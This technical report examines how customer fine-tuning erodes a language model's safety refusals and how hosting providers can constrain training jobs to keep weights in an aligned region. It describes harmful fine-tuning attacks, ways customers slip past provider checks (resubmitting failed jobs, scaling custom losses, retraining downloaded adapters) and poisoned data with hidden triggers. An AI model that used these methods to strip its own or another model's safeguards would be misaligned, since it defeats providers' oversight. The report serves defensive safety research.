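# Keeping a language model's safety training intact while a provider fine-tunes it on customer data

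## How customer fine-tuning works and why it weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Several companies that host large language models sell this as a service, usually called fine-tuning-as-a-service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer then sends requests to that copy. The company has already trained the original model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The customer's training can weaken those refusals, sometimes even when the customer's data contains nothing harmful.

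### From upload to deployment

The provider starts with a pretrained model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained when to refuse. The provider then gives it safety training, for example by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to guide the training. The result is the aligned model. We write w0 for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

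Customers need to do little to fine-tune a model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, asks for a file of at least 10 prompts with correct answers and suggests starting with 50. The customer also chooses a base model and a training method. When the job finishes, OpenAI returns an identifier that the customer includes in later requests to use the new model.

Providers run safety checks before deployment. Microsoft scans the uploaded data, fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. These checks can keep an unsafe model from being deployed, but they do not produce a safe model that also performs the customer's task.

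OpenAI is ending fine-tuning, at least as a self-serve service. It closed job creation to organizations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will stop taking jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027, though it will serve existing customized models until it retires their base models. Google still offers fine-tuning, and its 2026 tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows customers how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash.

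The weak point in this sequence is that providers do not repeat safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) notes that providers who skip this expensive RLHF step implicitly assume that the refusals will survive. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for not repeating it: running the full alignment dataset again for every customer costs too much, and a second round of safety training may undo some of what the customer paid for.

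### What the training optimizes

OpenAI's default method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the answers in the file. For N pairs of a prompt x and an answer y, it looks for weights w that make this loss small:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π_w(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights w assigns to answer y after prompt x. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the answer is a sum over its tokens. A token the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about −0.1 to that sum, while one it gives probability 0.01 adds about −4.6.

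The training signal depends on the same probabilities. At the model's output, the gradient on the correct token's score has size one minus that token's probability, so it is 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. If the file pairs a dangerous request with a compliant answer, an aligned model gives the opening words of that answer very little probability, so the example has a large effect on the weights from the first step. This is part of why a few such examples can matter in a large file. L(w) also measures only the examples in the file, so a change in the weights that improves the customer's task lowers the loss even if it makes the model more likely to help a burglar.

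Many providers do not adjust all the weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

W has d_out rows and d_in columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 8 × 4096 numbers, or 65,536 in total, which is 1/256 as many.

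Although LoRA trains relatively few parameters, it can change every entry of W, because the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Rank 8 restricts the update to at most eight independent directions but doesn't limit its size. LoRA is designed to reduce the resources needed for training, and any protection it gives to refusals is a side effect.

Small LoRA ranks are realistic for commercial services. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* said in 2024 that its hosted service used LoRA, and Google Cloud lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for tuning Gemini. For open models such as Llama 3.1, Google Cloud also offers full fine-tuning alongside LoRA, and its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes the full version as more expensive but with higher potential quality.

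### Measuring the damage

Three quantities recur in the experiments. The harmful ratio, p, is the share of harmful examples in the customer's dataset. The harmful score is the percentage of harmful test prompts for which a judge rates the model's answer unsafe. Task accuracy is the model's performance on test items from the customer's task that were not in the training file.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, which introduces a defence of the same name, used all three to show the problem. They took the version of Llama-2-7B that Meta released without safety training and aligned it on 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers. Then, acting as the customer, they fine-tuned the model on SST2, a task in which it labels the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. They trained it with LoRA at rank 8 for 20 passes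 over 5,000 examples, a fraction p of them harmful. For the harmful score, they gave the finished model 1,000 unseen BeaverTails prompts and used a moderation model to flag the unsafe answers. They measured task accuracy on 872 SST2 test sentences.

| Harmful ratio p | Harmful score, aligned first | Task accuracy, aligned first | Harmful score, never aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 95.30 | 24.1 |
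| 0.05 | 49.1 | 95.30 | 54.9 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 94.95 | 55.0 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 95.76 | 55.7 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 95.30 | 53.5 |

When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful (250 examples), the aligned model's harmful score rose by 14.5 points. Increasing the share from 5% to 30% added only another 4.5 points. The paper's text puts the rise at 5% at over 15 points with or without prior alignment, but its table gives 14.5 with alignment and 30.8 without. Each score was measured on 1,000 prompts and has a sampling error of about three points either way, so the half-point discrepancy doesn't matter.

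Task accuracy stayed around 95% up to p = 0.3 and was still about 91% when half the file was harmful, so a provider who watched only the customer's metric would have seen nothing wrong.

This 2024 result is for a small model. Before any customer training, the aligned model already gave unsafe answers to about 34% of the prompts, far more than one would expect of a commercial chatbot. Surprisingly, the last column shows that with clean data, the model that had no safety training scored as less harmful than the aligned one. A likely reason is that the harmful score counts unsafe answers, not refusals, so a useless reply to a dangerous question counts as safe.

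Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in commercial models, not just in weakly aligned research models. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes how researchers broke the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public fine-tuning service, using 10 examples at a cost of less than $0.20.

Numbers from different papers may not be comparable, because the judges differ. Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a harmful score. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes this rate with a language model as judge. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain and colleagues) counts an attack as successful whenever the reply lacks a refusal keyword, so gibberish would count as a success. It also reports a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, which is an average severity, not a percentage. The measure of task accuracy also varies. For mathematics problems,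 it is the share of correct final answers. Open-ended writing has no correct answer, so another model rates the output.

### Harmful and benign fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that weakens safety because some or all of the examples show the model complying with harmful requests. If none of them do (p = 0), the job is benign fine-tuning. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe one customer who poisons the model on purpose to create legal trouble for the provider, and another who collected harmful examples by accident and could not filter them out. They think the accident is more common.

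Studies disagree more about how much damage benign fine-tuning does. The same survey found that training on pure SST2 data barely affected the harmful score. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though less than harmful data caused. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and its safety score, assigned by a reward model, fell from about 5 to below 1. Guo and colleagues report a severe collapse in safety after 100 benign examples, but in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the damage from ordinary benign data comparatively modest.

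These groups used different models, data and judges, so averaging their results would be a mistake. The kind of task probably accounts for some of the spread. Learning to output "positive" or "negative" seems unlikely to teach a model much about complying with instructions, while a general instruction dataset consists almost entirely of examples of compliance.

Wang and colleagues treat harmful and benign cases together in *Safety Offset Learning*. If the customer's file answers a request that the aligned model would have refused, training shifts the model from refusing to answering, whether the request is dangerous or only looks dangerous. It is an open question whether that shift stays limited to the requests in the file or spreads to others. On this view, the harmfulness of the data is only a rough guide to the risk, and a file that passes a content filter can still weaken refusals.

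There are two usual explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusals, and the survey by Huang and colleagues ties each to a measurable loss. The first is that the model forgets its safety training. As the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rises, so does the model's loss on the provider's alignment data, meaning that safe answers become less probable. The second is that the model relearns harmful answers whose content it absorbed in pretraining, which the survey calls "revitalization". Training on purely harmful data lowers the loss on those examples and also on held-out harmful examples.

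The two accounts, forgetting and relearning, overlap. For any one request, the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so a model that gives more probability to complying has less left for refusing. Benign data can separate the accounts, because it contains no harmful answers to relearn. Even then, "forgetting" may be too strong a word. Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer in the model's intermediate layers, but a signal for compliance grew earlier and larger. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights, which would be hard to explain if the training had erased the refusals.

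In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues measured how the weights of Qwen3-8B move during benign fine-tuning. They trained copies of the model on harmful data to find harmful directions, and gave another copy more safety training to find a safe one. During benign fine-tuning, the weights moved steadily along the harmful directions and hardly at all along the safe one. The safety score dropped only from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance, then collapsed as they moved a little further. If this pattern is general, a provider may be able to let the weights move some way for the customer's benefit, provided it stops them before safety collapses or keeps them from moving along the most harmful directions.

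### Before, during and after the customer's job

A provider can act at three points. One is the original safety training, which it can change so that later fine-tuning does less harm. *Antibody* (2026) notes that this is economical because the provider does the work only once, before any customer arrives. But the protection has to survive fine-tuning that the provider has not yet seen. Vaccine, an early method of this kind, perturbs the model's internal features while training it to keep giving safe answers. *Lisa*, by Huang and colleagues, reports that a model aligned with Vaccine had a harmful score of 26.6 after fine-tuning on clean customer data, well below that of the ordinary aligned model. With 5% harmful data, the score reached 48.5, practically the same as the 49.1 without Vaccine.

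Defences applied during customer training change the fine-tuning job. *Surgery* (2026) describes them as limiting how far the model moves from the aligned model and filtering out harmful data. Other defences mix safety examples into the customer's file. The main objection to these defences is that the extra work must be repeated for every job.

Filtering alone lowers the harmful score considerably when the harmful share is small. In one comparison in the *Lisa* paper, it lowered the score from 46.2 to 35.0 at p = 0.1, but only to 41.2 at p = 0.5. The filter missed 7.71% of harmful examples, so about 19 of the 250 in a file like the one above would get through. It also has nothing to remove from a benign file.

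After fine-tuning, the provider can repair the weights before it serves the model. *Antibody* gives two reasons for waiting until then: defences at other stages may work only under certain training settings, and a repair gives the provider more control over what it releases. But the repair may remove some of what the model learned from the customer's data. A defence at one stage also does not protect the others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, warns that an attack after fine-tuning may bypass a defence built in beforehand.

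From here on, this report covers defences that the provider applies to the customer's fine-tuning job, either by changing the objective or optimizer during training or by correcting the resulting update. They all require the provider to control the job, since a customer who holds the weights can train without them.

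## What the provider controls, and how releasing the weights changes the problem

On most hosted services, the provider decides nearly everything about a fine-tuning job except the data. It loses that control once it publishes the weights.

### Who chooses what

The customer chooses the dataset D, in which a share p of the examples may be harmful. On OpenAI's service, the customer can also set the number of epochs (passes over the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (which scales each update). The provider chooses the rest: the starting weights, the loss, the optimizer that turns gradients into updates, the stopping rule, and any repair after training. The provider can then test the finished model and refuse to serve it.

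In their survey, Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider has two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and the other pairing them with harmful answers. The harmful answers must differ from those in the customer's file. Otherwise the defender would already know the attack data, and the experiment would not be a valid test of the defense.

The provider has an advantage because the customer must hand over the dataset D before training begins. The provider can inspect D and decide how strong a defence it needs before training on it. Inspection isn't enough by itself, though. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that screening examples one by one has limits.

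This division is slightly less strict in real services. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, after each of the last three epochs, so the customer has some control over when training stops. A safety limit therefore has to hold at every checkpoint the customer can use.

### Two optimization problems

When the provider runs the job, it faces a constrained problem:

minimize L(w; D) over w, subject to S(w) ≤ τ

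L(w; D) is the loss on the customer's data, S(w) is a measure of harm such as the harmful score, and τ is the highest value of S(w) the provider will accept. Huang et al. and Hossain et al. both describe the goals of a defence as resistance and stability. Resistance means the model stays safe after fine-tuning, which is the constraint S(w) ≤ τ. Stability means the model does the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence, which is why the provider still minimizes L(w; D).

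This problem always has a solution if the aligned model, w0, meets the limit. The provider can fall back on w0 or decline to serve anything, so at worst the customer is disappointed.

The provider can't easily train on S directly. The harmful score is a count, which gives no useful gradient. Defences therefore replace S with a quantity R that they can compute during training, such as the loss on safety examples or the distance from w0. Many add it to the objective as a penalty:

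L(w; D) + λ R(w)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A defence can keep its penalty low while the model becomes unsafe, so experiments are needed to show whether a small R means a small S.

If the provider releases the weights, the problem becomes:

choose w0 so that S(A(w0, D)) ≤ τ for every A and D within the attacker's means

Here A is any procedure the attacker applies to the weights, whether or not it involves training. The released model also has to remain useful. The provider now acts first, and the attacker then chooses both the data and the procedure, with as many attempts as the attacker's resources allow.

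An example with one weight shows why a penalty stops working once the weights are released. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the customer's data pull it toward 10, with loss ½(w − 10)². If the provider adds the penalty (λ/2)w² with λ = 9, training settles at w = 1. Someone who holds the weights can train without the penalty, and the weight then settles at 10, whether it starts from 0 or from the provider's result of 1.

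The released weights themselves therefore have to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines two defences that attempt this. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning runs during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still prefers refusals after each run. SEAM adjusts the weights so that training on harmful answers damages the model's general ability. TAR shows why it is difficult to cover "every A and D", because it trains against a sample of attacks that its designers chose, and a real attacker can choose another. In the paper's tests, simple attacks got through both defences, although TAR generally resisted them better than SEAM.

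### What follows from the difference

| | Provider runs the job | Provider releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the defence | Recurs with every job | Falls once, before release |
| Safety data | Available during each job, and the provider can update it | Useful only before release |
| Adaptation to the dataset | Provider can adjust the defence to each file | The same weights must withstand every file |
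| Testing | Provider tests the actual customized model | Provider can test only the modifications it simulates |
| After the job ends | Provider can filter, monitor and withdraw access | Provider cannot recall the copies |

A defence that computes a second gradient of the same size at every step roughly doubles the computation in every fine-tuning job. A one-time defence seems to need less computation, but its side effects reach all users of the model, including those who never fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues found that the safeguarded models generally followed ordinary instructions less well.

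Releasing the weights changes testing more than the table shows. Thinking Machines, which hosts fine-tuning and publishes models, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Its statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says refusals are not a durable safeguard for a published model, because users can train them away. So before release the company fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and measured how well they did on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. It concluded that the variants added no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

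Unlike the harmful score, this measures how much help a model could give once it has stopped refusing, so a model with limited abilities can pass even if its refusals are easy to remove. That works for Inkling, which Thinking Machines places below the frontier, but it is less reassuring for stronger models. The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

A provider that hosts the model also keeps some control after training. Microsoft filters users' prompts and models' answers and blocks requests above a severity threshold, though customers can configure these policies. Once the weights are published, the provider's remaining control is mostly legal. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for anyone who downloads its models, but a licence can't prevent them from training the models further.

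Sources disagree about how much hosting reduces risk. Thinking Machines places a fine-tuning service between ordinary access and open weights, because it has more potential for misuse than ordinary access but the host can still monitor use and revoke access. The policy brief from Stanford HAI argues that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer to open models in risk than policymakers assume. The brief relies on older experiments, including the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier. They are a good reason not to treat hosting in itself as a safeguard, but they are much weaker evidence about a service that constrains each fine-tuning job, since the researchers couldn't have switched off such a constraint.

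### Hard cases

#### Adapters that customers can download

Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, Tinker, trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, and customers can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere. Any constraint on the training job stops applying once the customer downloads the weights. A customer who wants to remove the model's refusals can continue training the downloaded weights without the constraint, or can skip the service and train the public base model.

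An ordinary customer has no reason to do either. An adapter that the constraint kept safe stays safe wherever that customer runs it, at least until someone trains it again. A provider-side defence can therefore prevent accidental damage to a downloadable model, though it does little against a determined attacker. Tests of safety-aware probing, a sharpness-aware training method, also cover what happens after release.

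Inkling falls under both threat models because it is available through Tinker and as a public download (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The model has 975 billion parameters, and just running the full-precision version takes at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, for example 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Controls on Tinker may therefore stop some people who lack this hardware, but they can't stop anyone who rents it and fine-tunes the downloaded weights.

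Releasing an adapter for a closed model is less risky, because the adapter is only a correction to W and a customer who doesn't have W can't run it. The risk returns if the provider accepts the adapter back, because the customer may have edited it, for instance by doubling BA. The provider would have to test the upload again as a new model. Microsoft's serverless service avoids this problem by letting customers use the fine-tuned model but not download it.

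#### Customers who write their own training loop

On Tinker, Thinking Machines gives users control over the algorithms and data while it runs the computing infrastructure. The documentation page *Loss Functions* shows how far that control goes. A customer can write any differentiable loss f that depends on ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N, the log-probabilities the model gives to the tokens in the data. The chain rule then gives:

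∇_w f = Σᵢ (∂f/∂ℓᵢ) ∇_w ℓᵢ

The customer's computer calculates ∂f/∂ℓᵢ for each token and sends these numbers to the server, which uses them to weight the tokens and compute the gradient. So the provider sees the tokens and these numbers, but not the customer's objective f. Fireworks AI, another provider, offers the same function.

The provider still holds the weights during training and could add a penalty to each update, but the customer now controls the scale of the loss. In the one-weight example, a customer who multiplies the loss by 1,000 moves the result from 1 to about 9.9 despite the provider's penalty. A hard limit on how far the weights may move would hold however much the customer scales the loss, and so would a rule that removes certain directions from the update. On services of this kind, a hard limit seems much better than a penalty.

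#### Reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the provider still runs the training loop, but the customer uploads prompts and a grader instead of example answers for the model to copy. The grader is a program or model that scores answers. OpenAI samples several answers to each prompt and updates the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

The harmful ratio p is not very informative in this setting, because the grader can reward harmful answers. The provider can keep the same safety constraint, S(w) ≤ τ, while maximizing the average grade instead of minimizing the loss on fixed answers.

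Reinforcement fine-tuning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate at a task won't learn it this way. By the same logic, if a model always refuses a request, the grader has no compliant answer to reward. But if the model complied even 1% of the time and the provider drew eight samples per prompt, about 8% of prompts would yield at least one compliant answer that the grader could reward.

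OpenAI screens the training and test files and checks the finished model. If a customer pauses a job to use the partly trained model, OpenAI first runs its safety screening on that snapshot.

#### Repeated jobs on one model

OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned, and Microsoft described the same option in early 2025. If the provider measures distance from the weights at the start of each job, the limit resets every time. In the one-weight example, the first job ends at 1. A second job that penalizes distance from 1 ends at 1.9, a third at 2.71, and a tenth at about 6.5. If every job instead penalizes distance from the original aligned weights, each one ends at 1.

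The provider therefore needs to keep w0 as the reference and know each model's history. Even then, the example is far simpler than a neural network, and only experiments can show how long protection lasts under extended or repeated training.

A customer can also get past the tests by resubmitting. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that a customer whose model fails learns which categories of harm caused the failure and can revise the data and try again. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed run. Honest customers need that feedback, but the same process gives a dishonest customer several attempts to meet a fixed threshold. Tests also measure behaviour only on the prompts they contain, and Hossain and colleagues note that poisoned data can implant hidden triggers that casual safety checks miss.

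#### Data the provider may not read

A provider can ban its staff from reading a customer's file and still run automatic checks. Microsoft runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer. It stores no training data as part of the evaluation and keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves the provider with little data for investigating borderline cases or noticing patterns across jobs.

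Defences that work on the weights suit this case well. The provider can measure the distance between w and w0, or remove directions from the update, without looking at any customer example. It can also mix in its own safety examples. If the customer forbids even automatic processing, the provider can't run ordinary training on the data. The customer would then need the weights to train the model independently.

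### What providers offer and disclose

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a further step in the wind-down described earlier. Since 2 July 2026, an organization can create fine-tuning jobs only if it has used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. *Deprecations* also gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model that OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning supported.

Other companies have been expanding their fine-tuning services. In April 2026, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini available from more than 13 regions and added three GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). It also hosts fine-tuning of open models, including small ones from Mistral. Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to the general public on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

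The three providers with the most relevant documents differ in how much they give the customer:

| Provider | Access in 2026 | What the customer controls | Disclosed safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recently active customers only, with no new jobs from 6 January 2027 | Data, starting model, epochs, batch size, learning-rate multiplier, and the grader in reinforcement fine-tuning | Data screening and tests of the finished model in 13 categories |
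| Microsoft | Open, with new features in April 2026 | Data, starting model, and the grader in reinforcement fine-tuning | Data check before training, model check before deployment, and filters during use |
| Thinking Machines | Open to the public | Data, loss and training loop | Terms of use, with monitoring, guardrails and withdrawal of access named as powers of a host |

Microsoft's account of its data and model checks dates from 2025 and covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so its current checks may differ. The model check simulates conversations with the customized model and uses thresholds that customers can't change.

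OpenAI, Microsoft and Thinking Machines do not disclose any constraint on the weights that is meant to preserve safety. Their published measures cover the training data, the finished model and its use. Several training settings resemble such a constraint, but none serves that purpose. LoRA limits only the rank of an update. In OpenAI's preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the customer can set beta, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour.

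Customers doing reinforcement learning on Tinker can add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Since the customer decides whether to include the penalty, it can't serve as a safeguard against that customer. Tinker's built-in version of PPO, a reinforcement learning method, has a fixed clipping range of 0.2, which removes the incentive to raise a rewarded token's probability more than 20% above its value when the model produced the answer. But the model keeps producing new answers as it learns, so the 20% is then measured from the updated model's probabilities. Ten successive increases of 20% would multiply a probability by about six.

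These companies may use a constraint they haven't disclosed, since a provider could add a penalty to its training code without changing anything the customer sees. But without published details or results, outsiders can't judge whether such a penalty works, so the public evidence has to come from researchers who run the training themselves.

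## What it means for weights to stay in an aligned region

The aligned region is the set of weights that meet the provider's safety limit:

Ω = {w : S(w) ≤ τ}

As in the provider's constrained problem, S(w) measures harm, or safety loss, and τ is its limit. Membership in Ω depends only on the final weights, so a model that has moved far from w0 can still be in Ω. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) measures S as the model's loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. It sets τ to the aligned model's own loss plus a tolerance ε, so w0 is always in Ω.

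### Why a provider can't compute the region

A provider can test one set of weights by running the model on safety prompts, but it can't test every possible set. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has 65,536 trainable numbers for a single matrix, and trying every combination of two values for each number would take 2^65,536 tests.

Each test also gives only an estimate, because the provider tests a sample of harmful requests but cares about all of them. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by requiring a margin. If a judge marks N answers safe or unsafe, the measured unsafe rate must be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) below the limit to give confidence 1 − β that the true rate is within the limit. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a provider with a 10% limit would have to measure 6.1% or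 less.

The same paper looks for the largest connected region around the starting weights in which every point meets a limit. Finding this region exactly is intractable, so the method searches for a box, meaning a lower and an upper bound for each weight. It then bounds the model's outputs over the whole box, which takes at most four times the compute of running the model normally. Any update that keeps the final weights inside the box meets the limit, up to the sampling error above, regardless of the customer's data.

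These bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the weights in the early layers of a deep network can be left with almost no room to change. The paper's experiments cover image classification, hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, which are much easier cases than refusals in a chatbot with billions of weights.

### Four stand-ins

Most defences use one of four conditions in place of Ω:

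| Stand-in | Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around the aligned model | The distance from w0 is at most r | A short move in a bad direction can break safety |
| Limit on changed outputs | Answers to chosen prompts stay close to the aligned model's | Answers to other prompts can change |
| Flat neighbourhood | The safety loss rises little for any move up to length ρ | Training can move further than ρ |
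| Allowed directions | The update uses only chosen directions | The choice can be wrong, or the update can go too far |

A limit on how far a model's outputs may change is usually a limit on their KL divergence from the aligned model's outputs. Springer, Lee and colleagues show in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that if the aligned model already matches the desired answers exactly, the rise in safety loss equals the average KL divergence on the safety prompts. The choice of prompts therefore matters, because limiting the divergence only on a customer's film reviews doesn't guarantee a limit on the rise in safety loss for requests about explosives.

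The simplest way to restrict the directions in which fine-tuning can move a model is to freeze some of its weights. A direction can also combine many weights. Kim and colleagues restrict such directions by changing the coordinates of each weight matrix before choosing what to freeze.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and the aligned model sits at x = 0, y = 0. Let the safety loss be

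S(x, y) = 50x² + 0.5y²

and set the limit at 0.5. If y stays at 0, x can move by 0.1 in either direction before the loss reaches the limit. If x stays at 0, y can move by 1. The aligned region is therefore an ellipse with half-widths 0.1 and 1.

The largest safe ball around the aligned model has radius 0.1. It covers only a tenth of the ellipse's area and limits y to 0.1, though y could safely reach 1. If the customer's task depends mostly on y, the provider gives up most of the available learning with no gain in safety.

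The provider could instead fix x at 0 and let y move freely. This allows every safe value of y, but it is safe only while y stays within 1. At y = 2, the loss is 2, four times the limit.

A third option is to make the model's safety less sensitive to x. If the coefficient of x² falls from 50 to 5, the half-width in x grows from 0.1 to about 0.32, and so does the radius of the largest safe ball.

Springer and colleagues give the general version. For a small update Δ to an aligned model that starts at its safest point, the rise in safety loss is approximately

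½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small move in each direction changes the model's answers to safety prompts. In the example, F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the paper estimates it one module at a time from compressed gradients. The formula is also only local, and a long fine-tuning job may leave the range where it holds.

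### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) explored the region around real aligned models in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* by adding random changes to the models' weights. For each layer, they drew a random direction, scaled it to the length of the layer's weights, and added α times the result, with α running from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, each layer's weights moved by a tenth of their length. They also made two-dimensional maps from pairs of random directions.

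At each point, Peng and colleagues gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal keyword. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. In all four, the attack success rate stayed about as low as the original model's over a range of α, then rose almost in a single step. They named the flat region the "safety basin". Its width and depth differed between models.

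At α = −0.25, Llama-2 still solved an arithmetic problem correctly but began writing a guide to spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused. At both ends of the range it produced gibberish, so the high attack success rate there partly reflects a broken model. The basin also appeared with a second set of harmful prompts and with Llama Guard 2, a moderation model, as the judge.

Pass/fail scoring partly explains the flat floor. A refusal can become less likely without changing a pass/fail score, as long as it is still the model's top choice. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins for mathematics and coding too when they scored each answer as pass or fail, but a smooth curve when they scored the probabilities of the answers. They think this threshold effect is only part of the explanation, because the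 wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct. Still, a flat attack success rate doesn't show that the underlying safety loss is flat. In the two-weight example, a test that reported only "within the limit" or "over the limit" would show a flat floor and a sudden edge, even though the loss rises from the first step.

The basin also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message). When Peng and colleagues removed it from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, the average safety margin across the same perturbed models fell from 74.11 to 20.78 on a scale of 100. A provider that lets customers write their own system prompts should therefore measure S under more than one system prompt.

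### Why random directions are a poor guide to training

A random update spreads its movement over all the weights, so almost none of it goes into any one weight. Suppose the example had a million weights, one with coefficient 50 and the rest with coefficient 0.5. A random update of length 0.9 would raise the safety loss to about 0.405, which is inside the limit. An update of the same length along the sensitive weight alone would raise it to 40.5. Testing a few hundred random directions would probably not reveal the sensitive weight.

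Each step of fine-tuning follows the gradient of the customer's loss, so its direction isn't random. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the path of fine-tuning. They plotted that path as the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Five passes over 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2 out of the basin, while a model trained on those examples plus 100 safe ones stayed inside.

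They conclude that safety remains intact as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin. That is true almost by definition, because the basin is the area where the model tests as safe. The conclusion would be more useful to a provider if random perturbations could locate the edge before training, but these experiments don't show that they can. The paper also offers its average safety margin as a predictor of fine-tuning risk. Llama-2 had a higher margin than Vicuna, and after training on 10 harmful examples, its attack success rate on 520 prompts was 85.2%, compared with 89.2% for Vicuna. A four-point gap between two models is weak evidence, especially when both had lost nearly all their safety.

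Chen and colleagues compared directions more directly, scaling them all to the same length. Random directions gave a basin. The worst direction they could find gave a cliff, with every tested ability collapsing after a very short move. Fine-tuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B fell between these extremes:

- The direction to the developer's own further-trained version looked much like a random one.
- One pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and sharper curve.
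- Ten training steps on harmful AdvBench examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, likewise object to treating all directions alike, and describe a "narrow safety basin" instead.

It is possible to get a guarantee for every direction out of tests with random noise, but it is very weak. Chen and colleagues consider a provider who adds fresh random noise of size σ to each weight before serving the model. If the noised aligned model passes a safety test with probability p, then after an update of length d the noised model passes with probability at least

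Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They report σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. An update of length 0.003 then guarantees only a 61% pass rate. Yet the noise itself, spread over some 7 billion weights, has a total length of about 250. The model tolerates a random move of 250, but the guarantee for an arbitrary move has nearly run out at 0.003.

### Small, flat and well-directed

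A statement that fine-tuning "stays in the safe region" can mean that the update is small, that the region is wide, or that the update points in a safe direction. These are separate claims, and the two-weight example shows how they come apart. The limit is still 0.5:

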